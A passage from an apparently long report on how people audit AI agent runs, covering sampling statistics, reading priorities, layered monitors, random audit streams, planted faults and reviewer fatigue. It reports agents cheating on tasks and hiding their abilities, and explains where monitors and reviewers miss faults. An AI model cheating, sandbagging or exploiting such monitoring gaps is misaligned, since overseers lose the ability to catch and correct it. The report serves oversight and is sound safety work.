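Financial auditors use samples to test whether a company follows its own controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. In an example from AS 2315, an auditor tolerates a failure rate of up to 5% and tests 60 items. If none fail, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If two or more fail, the auditor might conclude that the risk is too high. The rule of three gives the same 5% limit when there are no failures, since 3/60 is 5%.

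The PCAOB standard separates sampling risk, the risk that the sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else that can go wrong. An auditor who examines every item can still miss an error by using an unsuitable test or failing to recognise the error in a document. According to the standard, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible, and the risk model in its appendix assumes that they have. (An amended version of the paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.) Experiments with people checking agents' work give no reason to assume that this risk is negligible for trajectories. If reviewers catch half of the faults, reviewing 60 trajectories in which they find no faults only puts an upper limit of 10% on the fault rate. If they catch 13.6% of the faults, the upper limit is 37%.

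Two of the PCAOB's rules would transfer well to trajectory audits. Auditors should ideally be able to select items from the whole period under review, so a team shouldn't estimate a year's fault rate from a single week. An item that an auditor can't test, perhaps because a document is missing, ordinarily counts as a failure. An audit team could likewise count a trajectory as a failure if tool results are missing or reviewers gave up on it. Otherwise the longest and most confusing runs, which could well have the most faults, may drop out of the sample.

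The standard also notes that sampling recorded transactions cannot reveal omitted ones. If a harmful action was never logged, s is zero for that fault, so no number of readings will reveal it.

### What a random sample can't do

A sample can be large enough to estimate the fault rate and still leave almost every fault in place. If 0.1% of the large developer's trajectories are faulty, reviewers who catch half the faults they see would find about nine of the 10,000 faulty trajectories each year, which is enough for a rough estimate. In Dodge and Romig's plans, sampling improves the product because inspectors check every item in a lot that fails. An agent developer can rarely afford that, so sampling helps mainly when reviewers can trace a fault to something the developer can change for all runs, such as a confusing instruction or access to a live database.

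Many trajectories can be faulty even when reviewers find no faults in a sample. If they found none in the developer's 17,600 readings, the upper limit on p would be 0.034%, which allows for up to 3,400 faulty trajectories a year. If they found none in the small company's 352 readings, the limit would be much weaker, at 1.7%, but would allow for only about 50. The developer could therefore have far more faults than the small company, even though it knows its fault rate more precisely.

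Random samples are least useful for catching faults that would be catastrophic even once. A single run might leak every customer's records, and a reviewer reading 0.18% of runs would almost certainly not read it. Both older fields make an exception for such faults. Dodge and Romig say that sampling may not be suitable for characteristics vital to a product if full inspection is feasible. The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could by itself contain a material error. Audit teams can likewise sample risky trajectories more often, but they then have to correct for the unequal chances of selection when they estimate the overall fault rate.

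Runs that share a model or prompt also tend to fail together. This doesn't bias a sample drawn at random from all of last month's runs, because each run still had the same chance of selection. It matters when a team selects runs in groups. Suppose it picks 30 tasks and reads ten runs of each. If all ten runs of a task always succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent results, and the limit after a clean sample is 10% rather than 1%, even with perfect reviewers. For less extreme cases, the usual correction is

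effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs read per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 readings are worth about 55.

Shared causes also make it risky to predict next month's fault rate from last month's. An agent might handle every run correctly until an outside service changes its date format, and then get every later run wrong. Reviewers can also share a gap in their knowledge, and hiring more people with the same gap won't catch the faults they miss.

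A model update creates a similar problem, because the old sample came from an agent that no longer runs. ISO 2859-1 covers products from one producer using one process, and must be applied separately when either differs. By that logic, the count should restart after a new model, a rewritten prompt or a new set of tools. The small company's engineer reads eight trajectories a week and would need about nine months to reach 300. If the model changed every 13 weeks, the engineer could read at most 104 trajectories per version. With a detection rate of 50%, the lowest possible limit would be 5.8%.

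The old readings may still be useful if the new version behaves much like the previous one. ISO's technical report includes guidance on turning earlier evidence into a prior distribution, a formal starting estimate that new results revise. But the team would have to judge how much weight to give the earlier evidence, and an update that fixed most old faults might also have introduced a new one that could not appear in any earlier trajectory.

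## Which trajectories should a person read, and how closely?

A random sample can show roughly how often an agent goes wrong, but reviewers who read one run in 500 will miss nearly all the faults. To catch more of them in the same hours, a team has to pick the runs where a reviewer is likely to find one.

### What one reading is worth

A reading pays for itself when the loss it averts, on average, is larger than the cost of the reviewer's time:

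p × s × L > t × w

Here p is the probability that this run is faulty, s is the detection rate, L is the loss averted by catching a fault, t is the reading time in hours and w is the reviewer's hourly cost. Suppose catching a fault saves $100,000, the reviewer notices half of the faults, and a half-hour reading costs $50. The reading is worthwhile if p is above 50 / (0.5 × 100,000), or one in 1,000. For a reviewer who notices only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about one in 270.

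False alarms also raise the threshold, though often not by much. If the reviewer flags 5% of sound runs and each false alarm takes $100 of an engineer's time, the average cost of a reading rises by about $5, and the threshold rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. If each false alarm costs $1,000, the threshold doubles to 2 in 1,000.

L is usually smaller than the damage the fault does, because an audit happens after the run. Suppose losing the 3,118 invoices for good would cost the company in the billing example $100,000, and restoring them from a backup would cost $10,000. A reviewer who finds the deletion while the backup exists averts a loss of $90,000. If the company overwrites its backups after 30 days, a reviewer who reaches the trajectory on day 31 can't get the invoices back. Reading it may still help, since the agent's settings might still point at the live database, in which case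 the next cleanup would delete more. But the team would have done better to read this run before runs whose faults will cost no more to correct next month.

A team that simply reads its riskiest runs can waste much of its time. Take three kinds of run, with reviewers who cost $100 an hour:

| Kind of run | p | s | L | Reading time | Value of a reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documentation | 2% | 70% | $500 | 12 minutes | $7 | $20 |
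| Answering customers' emails | 1% | 60% | $2,000 | 6 minutes | $12 | $10 |
| Repairing billing software | 0.2% | 40% | $100,000 | 30 minutes | $80 | $50 |

The documentation runs are the only ones not worth reading, even though they are ten times as likely as the billing runs to contain a fault. If the team doesn't have enough hours to read both the billing runs and the emails, it should start with the billing runs, because reading them yields $160 of value per hour, compared with $120 for the emails.

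*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same argument about answers from language models. It proposes prioritizing reviews by how likely the answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could act on the error, how much the error matters and what the review costs. In a test built from public data, with a budget to review 20% of answers, ranking by review value and ranking by risk alone nearly tied on exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by value did better on a measure of what remained after review, because the two rankings caught different errors. That advantage depends on the test's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on. An audit team would have to make similar assumptions, and its estimates of L will often be little better than guesses.

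### A few long readings or many short ones

A team with a fixed number of hours catches the most faults by maximising its detection rate per hour of reading. If s(t) is the detection rate when a reviewer spends time t on each run, the best t maximises s(t) / t.

In the absence of measurements, the following curve is only an illustration. A reviewer spends the first 10 minutes working out what the agent was supposed to do, and finds nothing. After that, detection rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

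s(t) = 1 − e^(−(t − 10)/20), with t in minutes

One full-time reviewer with 880 reading hours a year, and a fault rate of 1%, would get these results:

| Time per run | Runs read | Detection rate | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3,520 | 22% | 7.8 |
| 20 minutes | 2,640 | 39% | 10.4 |
| 27 minutes | 1,956 | 57% | 11.2 |
| 40 minutes | 1,320 | 78% | 10.3 |
| 60 minutes | 880 | 92% | 8.1 |

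The best time to spend on each run is about 27 minutes, though the reviewer will still miss more than 40% of the faults. Reading for longer would reveal some of those, but the reviewer would find more by spending that time on a new run. Any time between 20 and 40 minutes gives a result within 10% of the best, so a team doesn't need to know precisely how the number of faults found changes with reading time.

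The orientation time matters more. If it fell from 10 minutes to 5, the best reading time would drop to about 18 minutes and the reviewer would find a quarter more faults. A team might shorten orientation by giving each reviewer runs from one agent or one project, so that they don't have to learn a new setting every half-hour. With no orientation time at all, on this curve, a reviewer would find the most faults by looking at as many runs as possible, each as briefly as possible.

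That conclusion should not be applied to faults that are visible only when separate steps are read together. For a fault like the one in the billing run, which is split between steps 61 and 140, s(t) may stay near zero for an hour and then jump, which pushes the best time much later. A team that set its reading time by counting the faults it found would tend to choose short readings, because its reviewers would find the obvious faults quickly and the ones they missed would not be counted.

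Reading time should also vary by run. If a team can buy more hours, it should keep reading a run until another minute costs more than it is likely to save. At $100 an hour and with the same curve, that means about 32 minutes for a run with a one in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 fault, and about 78 minutes if the chance is one in 100.

Reviewers can also read in two stages, looking quickly at many runs and reading only the suspicious ones in full. Suppose they spend five minutes on each run's list of actions, then flag 80% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones for a 40-minute reading. In 100 hours, at a fault rate of 1%, they would find about four faults, compared with 1.3 if they gave every run they opened a 27-minute reading. The two-stage method finds more faults as long as reviewers flag more than about a quarter of the faulty runs at the first stage. They might well flag the billing run,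 since anyone who had seen a cleanup script go wrong would notice "Run the cleanup script" in the list.

### Reading part of a trajectory

Another way to save time is to read only part of each run. A reviewer who opens 20 of the billing run's 200 steps at random has a 10% chance of seeing a fault that is visible in only one step, and about a 1% chance of opening both steps of a fault that depends on two. A block of 20 consecutive steps can't include both steps of the billing fault, 61 and 140, because the block would have to be at least 80 steps long.

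Faults of this kind may be common. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom typically appeared another 67% of the run later. In a 200-step run, the error would enter around step 36 and the symptom would appear about 134 steps later. Wang and colleagues left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass." The billing run would be about twice that length, so the study provides little direct evidence about runs like it.

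Some harmful sequences contain no single step that a reviewer would object to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in a model used internally that could work unattended for very long periods. The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. If the model appears to be crossing a boundary, the monitor can pause the session for the user to review. In a replay of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The replay used only a small set of situations, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

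A person can sometimes safely judge part of a run if someone or some program has first worked out which parts belong together. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of how agents handle safety over long tasks, gives its human reviewers a short packet instead of the full record. The packet contains the user's objective, the relevant policy, the disputed turns with their tool calls and results, and the state of the environment before and after. For the billing run, such a packet could show step 140 next to a note that the database was live and had lost 3,118 rows, and a reviewer would need a minute or two to see the problem.

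But a packet only helps with runs already selected for review. *BLINDSPOT* sends a run to a person when its automated judges disagree, when their confidence is low, when the evidence supports more than one reading, or when certain other conditions are met. If every judge confidently accepts the deletion, nobody gets a packet. The packet also shows the reviewer each judge's label and confidence, which could lead the reviewer to agree with a judge instead of examining the evidence. A team could avoid that by showing the labels only after the reviewer gives a verdict.

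### Which runs look risky?

The value of reading a run depends on p, which a team has to estimate from signals it can collect without reading the run. One obvious signal is the agent's confidence in its own work.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human review different agents need when their confidence can be used to decide which answers a person checks. The agents audited hospital records, answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a policy decided whether to accept the answer or send it to a clinician. The researchers used some of the cases to look for the policy that reached a chosen reliability while sending the fewest answers to a clinician. They then tested that policy, unchanged, on cases they had held back. The study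 covered 16 agent systems and 750 cases.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, getting 72.8% and 72.5% of cases right. To qualify for a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. In a hospital with 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

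Both percentages depend on more than how well confidence picks out errors. If clinicians never made mistakes, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its expected accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. The actual requirement is 39.2%, more than three times as much. Presumably, this is partly because the system must score above 76% by a margin for the held-back cases to support the target statistically. Reviewer errors would also increase the amount of review needed. Comparing the two agents is more informative than either figure alone, and the comparison applies to this task, target and type of policy.

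An agent can also be confident and wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how many errors would reach a reviewer when people could check only some of language models' answers to financial questions. When they could check 20% of the answers, methods that ranked answers by visible signs of uncertainty caught between 7% and 25% of the confident errors. Choosing answers at random would have caught 20%. The worst methods did considerably worse than that because they selected answers that looked doubtful and so missed most of the confident errors.

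Probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its words, did better. The two in this study caught 26% to 40% of the confident errors at the same budget. The researchers also tried a two-stage policy that spent part of the budget on visibly uncertain answers and the rest on those the probe ranked highest. It added at most 2.4 percentage points to the share of all errors caught. For one model, it caught only 16% of the confident errors, compared with 26% for the probe alone, because four-fifths of the budget went to visibly uncertain answers. These were small models answering single questions, so the percentages won't carry over to agents. But any method based on visible hesitation would have missed the billing agent's work, which ended with 214 passing tests and no sign of doubt.

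The user's reaction is another signal. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then assess whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the user lost everything in them.

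A doubled risk is useful, but most violations still occur in other conversations. Suppose that mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. The 1,000 conversations contain 20 violations and the other 9,000 contain 90, so reading all 1,000 would cover only 18% of the total. The factor of two may also be somewhat inflated, because a model that has just read an annoyed user's complaints may be more likely to find fault with the assistant. The signal also depends on the user noticing the violation. Nobody was watching the billing agent at step 140, and its user got the correct totals they had asked for.

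The most direct approach is to have a model read the whole run and judge it. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on agent transcripts that people had already labelled for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When allowed false alarms on 5% of sound transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task and around 80% of those in which an agent had hidden its abilities. In most of the cases of hidden abilities, the agent had been instructed to hide them.

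A 5% false-alarm rate is high for catching individual faults. In a million runs with a fault rate of 0.1%, a monitor with 80% detection would flag 800 faulty runs and about 50,000 sound ones. Reading them all, at half an hour each, would occupy 29 full-time reviewers for a year. That could still be worth paying for, because the fault rate among flagged runs is 1.6%, well above the threshold of one in 1,000 from the $100,000 example. Among the other runs it is 0.02%, well below the threshold.

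Hall and Thompson conclude that such models aren't yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second conclusion applies best to fairly common misbehaviour, because when faults are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the estimate very inaccurate.

A team can also use the faults its reviewers have found to decide where to look next. OpenAI's LASER method finds conversations worth evaluating by combining simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models in repeated rounds. Such searches are efficient, but they can lead reviewers towards the kinds of faults they already know.

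### Why some readings should be random

Suppose an organisation's agents complete a million runs, and its monitor flags 10,000 of them. People read 1,000 of the flagged runs and 1,000 of the others, choosing at random within each group:

| | Runs | Read | Faults found | Each find stands for | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 runs | 500 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 runs | 0 |

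Dividing the runs into groups and sampling each separately is called stratified sampling. Since the team read one flagged run in ten, each fault it found there stands for ten, and the estimate for the group is 500. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each fault counts as one divided by its run's chance of selection. Without the weights, the team might conclude from 50 faults in 2,000 readings that 2.5% of all runs, or 25,000, were faulty. That estimate would be 50 times too high, because flagged runs make up half of the readings but only 1% of all runs.

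The estimate of zero for the other group is much less certain. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 1,000 runs is compatible with a fault rate of up to 0.3%, which would be 2,970 of the 990,000 runs. So even if reviewers were perfect, the monitor could have flagged anywhere from about one in seven of the faulty runs to all of them. If reviewers notice only half of the faults they see, the estimate for the flagged runs doubles to 1,000 and the upper limit for the others rises to nearly 6,000.

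If the team had used all 2,000 readings on flagged runs, it would have found about 100 faults instead of 50, but it would have known nothing about the other 990,000 runs. Even a large number of confirmed alerts shows only that some flags are right, which does not prove that the monitor works. To learn how many faults the monitor misses, people have to read runs that it did not flag. This is the purpose of a random stream, which selects runs by chance, whether or not the monitor flagged them.

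How much of the reading should be random depends on what the team wants. To catch as many faults as possible now, it should read only flagged runs. To estimate the total number of faults, it should read mostly unflagged ones. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the readings is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a fault rate p. If 5% of the flagged runs and 0.1% of the others are faulty, about 93% of the readings should go to unflagged runs. No formula can settle how to divide the hours between the two aims, but a team that reads no runs at random can't tell when its monitor stops working.

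A team can divide runs into more groups than flagged and unflagged. It could read every run that touched a live database, one in ten of those that used shell commands, and one in 1,000 of the rest. It would then count each fault as 1, 10 or 1,000. Every run must have some chance of selection, and the team has to record that chance at the time because it may not be able to work it out later. When the chance is very small, a single fault can change the estimate a lot. In the case above, one fault among the unflagged readings would have raised the estimated total from 500 to 1,490.

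### Screening in layers

Automated investigation can be expensive too. METR used AI agents to help examine about 1,300 transcripts from a 2026 hacking incident involving a swarm of agents. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson report that the investigation cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, though it also covered a message board the swarm had used. At that rate, investigating ten million runs, a year's output for the large developer in the coverage example, would cost $3 billion. METR also warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable.

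A cheaper arrangement is to screen everything lightly and investigate only what looks suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers: activation probes, which examine the model's internal activity (layer 0); a reviewer built on a language model (layer 1); an investigative agent (layer 2); and an automated investigation (layer 3). Human responders follow these layers, and OpenAI wants them to be able to intervene before an incident escalates.

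Each extra layer removes false alarms, but it can also remove real faults. If a faulty run must pass through four layers to reach a human reviewer, and each layer passes on 90% of faulty runs, about 66% reach the reviewer. If the reviewer notices half of those, the whole system catches about 33%. These figures assume that the layers err independently. If they tend to miss the same runs, more faults reach the reviewer, but the ones that don't are harder to discover.

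One remedy is to pass on a random share of the runs that a layer would otherwise drop. If the first layer passes on 5% of them and later layers find ten faults in that sample, the first layer would have missed about 200 in total. The sample is a useful check on the first layer at a modest cost, since software does most of the extra work. It can't reveal a fault that every layer misses, so people still need to read some of the sampled runs.

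OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits can find incidents that no one noticed and that are therefore missing from the records. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment as one way the company measures alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. Using alert counts to measure how agents behave also requires an estimate of what the monitors miss.

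### Do random audits deter faults?

Tax authorities audit few returns, but the possibility of an audit affects many people who are never audited. If the same were true of agents, reading 0.18% of trajectories could do far more good than just catching a few faults.

The economist Gary Becker argued in a 1968 article on crime and punishment that someone who might break a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty. Suppose a contractor who sets up agents for a company can save $500 by skipping a required safety check, but will lose that gain and pay $9,500 if an audit reveals it. Skipping the check is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 500 / (500 + 9,500), or 5%. If auditors notice half of the skipped checks in the jobs they audit, the company must audit one job in ten. With a penalty of $99,500, it would need to audit only one in 100. Raising penalties costs little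 and audits are expensive, so the argument favours rare audits with severe penalties. In practice, the contractor may be unable to pay, and a severe penalty does great harm if it follows a false alarm.

Becker's argument takes the audit rate as given. Game theorists have studied what happens when the auditor is also choosing, in what they call inspection games. If contractors always do the check, the company has no reason to keep paying for audits. If it stops, they have no reason to keep doing the check. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. The company audits often enough that contractors gain nothing on average by skipping the check, and contractors skip it often enough that an audit just pays for itself, which happens when

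p × s × L = t × w

With a $50 audit, a 50% detection rate and a $100,000 loss, contractors would skip the check on one job in 1,000, the rate at which an audit is just worth its cost. A larger penalty would let the company audit less, but it would not change how often contractors skip the check, because that depends only on the cost of an audit and the loss it averts. The company can do better by committing to an audit rate slightly above 10% and keeping to it even after a long run of clean results, because contractors would then always do the check. This is a reason to fix the size of a random stream in advance instead of cutting it whenever reviewers stop finding anything.

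All of this depends on someone who knows that audits happen and has something to lose. The billing agent deleted the invoices because it had lost track of a setting, and the threat of a penalty would not have prevented that. An agent doesn't pay a fine, and it starts each run with no information about earlier audits unless someone provides a record. Its developers can retrain it or remove its access to the live database, but only after they find the fault, so faults in unread runs remain uncorrected. Audits can still influence the engineers who give agents that access. If engineers know that one run in ten is audited and that they will have to answer for careless settings, some will check the settings before they start the agent.

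## What keeps reviewers effective?

A team can choose the right trajectories to review and still miss most of the faults in them, because its reviewers are tired, hurried or reluctant to flag problems. Airports, hospitals and laboratories have tried several remedies, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Planting known faults

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives or bombs to some of the passenger bag images that security officers inspect. It typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. It also records every miss, and EU rules require extra training for officers whose hit rate falls below a set level.

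An audit team could plant faulty trajectories in its review queue in the same way. This would tell reviewers about their misses, which they otherwise rarely hear about, and it would let the team estimate the detection rate, s. If the team plants k faults and reviewers catch c of them, then

s ≈ c / k, with a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / k)

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted faults. The estimate is 60%, and the margin is 15 percentage points either way. That uncertainty carries over to anything the team calculates from s, such as the highest fault rate compatible with 300 clean readings:

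| Faults planted | Reading time at half an hour each | Range for s if reviewers catch 60% | Limit on the fault rate after 300 clean readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 hours | 45–75% | 1.3–2.2% |
| 100 | 50 hours | 50–70% | 1.4–2.0% |
| 400 | 200 hours | 55–65% | 1.5–1.8% |

The large developer's ten reviewers read 17,600 trajectories a year, so reading 400 with planted faults would take about 2% of their time. The small company's engineer reads only 352 a year, so even 40 with planted faults would make up 11% of the total.

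Comparing individual reviewers takes many planted faults. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between officers rather than luck. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison, after about 100 images per officer. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images. A manager who sends a reviewer home after one missed fault is therefore mostly responding to chance, since even a reviewer who detects 60% of faults will miss two in a row 16% of the time.

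Planting also changes how people search. In an experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Real targets were rare, but the researchers added extra displays that always contained a target, usually the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Feedback improved performance overall, though planting helped even without it. A team that plants only deleted databases may therefore make reviewers better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting a misread tax rule.

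Some of the gain comes from reviewers flagging more readily. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planting targets, which raised the share of images with something to find from 4% to 44%. People took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds when there were no planted targets and a second person checked each image. They found more targets, but in the more realistic of two experiments they also raised more false alarms, and the researchers found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. This could still be worthwhile for an audit team, since a missed fault usually does far more harm than a needless query. But if clean trajectories also took two-thirds longer to read, the team would cover many fewer of them.

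The estimate of s will probably be too high, because planted faults tend to be easier than real ones. Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who did well on planted images also did better on these tests, so the planted images do measure some real detection skill. But officers caught only 79% of the items in 1,184 covert tests, lower than their hit rate on planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat added to a bag.

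Faking a trajectory is harder than faking an X-ray. Someone who inserts a deletion at step 140 has to make every later result consistent with the missing rows. To plant a fault split between steps 61 and 140, they may have to rewrite the 78 steps in between. Teams will be tempted to plant faults that fit in a single step, which are also the easiest to catch. Reusing faults from past audits avoids the forgery, but it only includes faults that someone managed to find. A better method might be to run the agent on a copy of the system that contains a trap, such as a settings file that points to the wrong database, so that the agent produces a consistent record of its own mistake.

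### Breaks, rotation and load caps

European airports limit officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, a rule apparently based on vigilance research and not on studies of baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested a one-hour limit with 22 baggage screeners at a working airport. Over four months, their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Detection declined only when many bags arrived per minute and the officers sped up to keep pace. The paper also describes an earlier airport study in which officers who had to inspect more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At lower rates, detection held steady.

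This favours limiting how fast reviewers work over limiting how long they work. An audit team could cap how many trajectories each person reads per hour, or at least avoid quotas that push people to read faster. The threshold for a heavy load in trajectory review is unknown, and it probably depends more on how complex the runs are than on how many there are.

Norman Mackworth, who devised the clock test, found that a half-hour break restored performance, according to Klein and Feltmate. They also describe an experiment where 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. In Helton and Russell (2015), *Rest is best*, 266 students watched for ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of a screen. After about two minutes, some rested for just under two minutes, some carried on, and some switched to watching for a rare letter. Those who rested became better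 at telling targets from other ovals. The other two groups became worse by almost the same amount, though the group that switched slowed down less. Moving a reviewer from one agent's logs to another's may therefore provide little of the benefit of a rest.

But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that ten-minute breaks made no difference to detection in an hour of simulated baggage screening, because the performance of officers who worked straight through did not decline either. The breaks did reduce distress. In *Face matching in a long task*, by Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015), 25 students judged whether 1,000 pairs of photographs showed the same person, with a five-minute break after every 200. When the photographs showed different people, accuracy fell from just over 80% to about 50%, much as it had in a group without breaks. Having people change rooms didn't help either. The students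 set their own pace, which seems to protect radiologists, but they sped up, from 17 minutes for the first 200 pairs to less than ten for the last 200.

Longer breaks seem to work better than short ones, but the benefit is temporary. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, a 15-minute rest sped up responses immediately afterward, but the benefit was gone by the end of the session. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, concluded that they reduce fatigue but don't improve performance on mentally demanding tasks.

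Breast-screening data suggest that a break can also make people more willing to flag cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day. The rate fell as they read, then rose back to 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes. Because the extra recalls were mostly false alarms, the researchers oppose fixed limits on session length and would let experts choose their own. An audit team whose reviewers flag too little might still want such breaks.

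Ten minutes of rest after every 20 minutes of reading would cut reading time by a third. To find as many faults as before, reviewers would have to raise their detection rate by half, for example from 40% to 60% of the faults in what they read. None of the experiments gives reason to expect an increase that large. Reviewers lose much less reading time if they spend the ten minutes on work they have to do anyway, such as writing up a finding or talking to an engineer. Teams have other good reasons to give reviewers breaks, but they should not assume that breaks will raise the detection rate.

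### A second reader

If two reviewers each catch half of the faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%, because both miss a fault only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. They catch fewer if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose half of the faults are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 10%. Each reviewer still catches half of all faults, but both miss 1% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, so together they catch only 59%. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

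Reviewers' misses seem to overlap. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-search experiment in which a second person tended to miss the same targets as the first. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the evidence on double reading inconclusive, because another laboratory study found that it led to fewer misses of rare targets. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed English breast-screening data in which two specialists read each case. Screening found 8,761 women with cancer, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years. Two readers thus found about 81% of the total, although some of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening. The figure doesn't show how many cancers one reader would have found.

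Overlap in what reviewers miss is likely to be a serious problem in trajectory review. For example, two engineers who write billing code on the same team may both be unaware that one settings file controls two databases. A second reviewer with a different background, such as someone who runs the databases, would probably add more than another engineer with the same training.

People may also try less hard when they know someone else will check the same work, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The first reader relies on the second to catch anything subtle, and the second assumes the first has already done so. If this lowered each reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 35%, the pair would catch at most 58%, even if their misses were independent. If it fell to 29%, two readers would do no better than one attentive reader. A team can reduce the risk by hiding the first verdict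 from the second reader and not telling either of them which trajectories will be read twice.

Double reading also makes it possible to estimate how many faults a reviewer catches. If one reviewer finds ten real faults and the other independently finds six of the same ten, the second reviewer's detection rate is about 60%. This method uses real faults instead of planted ones, but its estimate is far too high when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. In the example with easy and hard faults, it would put the detection rate at 82% when the true figure was 50%.

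Two reviewers find more faults in the same hours if they read different trajectories than if they both read the same one. When each reviewer catches 50% of faults, double reading finds a quarter fewer per hour, even if the two reviewers' misses are independent. It therefore makes sense mainly for the few runs in which a missed fault would have very serious consequences.

### Tools that find and summarise the evidence

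Software can also reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Inspect Scout scans and searches the records of AI evaluations, with or without a language model. Docent gives users a language-model assistant for exploring patterns across many transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on Inspect Scout that arranges a whole run along a timeline.

Transect uses two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners copy recorded facts, such as messages from a human operator or the number of tokens used at each turn, without calling a language model. Judged scanners use language models to label what the agent was doing, with categories the team defined beforehand. A reviewer can click any label or event to open the part of the transcript it came from.

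Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent handed work to other agents 79 times, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens. Reading it all at 240 words a minute would take a person about 680 hours. The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of developing hypotheses. A reviewer who sampled pages could not easily have seen that. But one run can't show whether people who use the tool miss fewer faults.

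In Automated Information Triage, presented in a keynote at ICML in 2026, experts first define success, the expected milestones and the rules for judging the run. Scanners and language models then produce an account of the run and a list of key decisions, with links to the evidence. The keynote's abstract leaves open whether these signals are valid, whether they work on other tasks, and at what point helping a reviewer becomes replacing the reviewer's judgement.

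How much such tools help depends partly on how well models can find faults. The models in Hall and Thompson's tests did fairly well, but they were judging whole transcripts. Finding the step where the fault occurred is a different task, and people often disagree about which step it is. A tool that marks a region to read may therefore be more useful than one that names a single step, because naming the wrong step could draw the reviewer away from the real fault.

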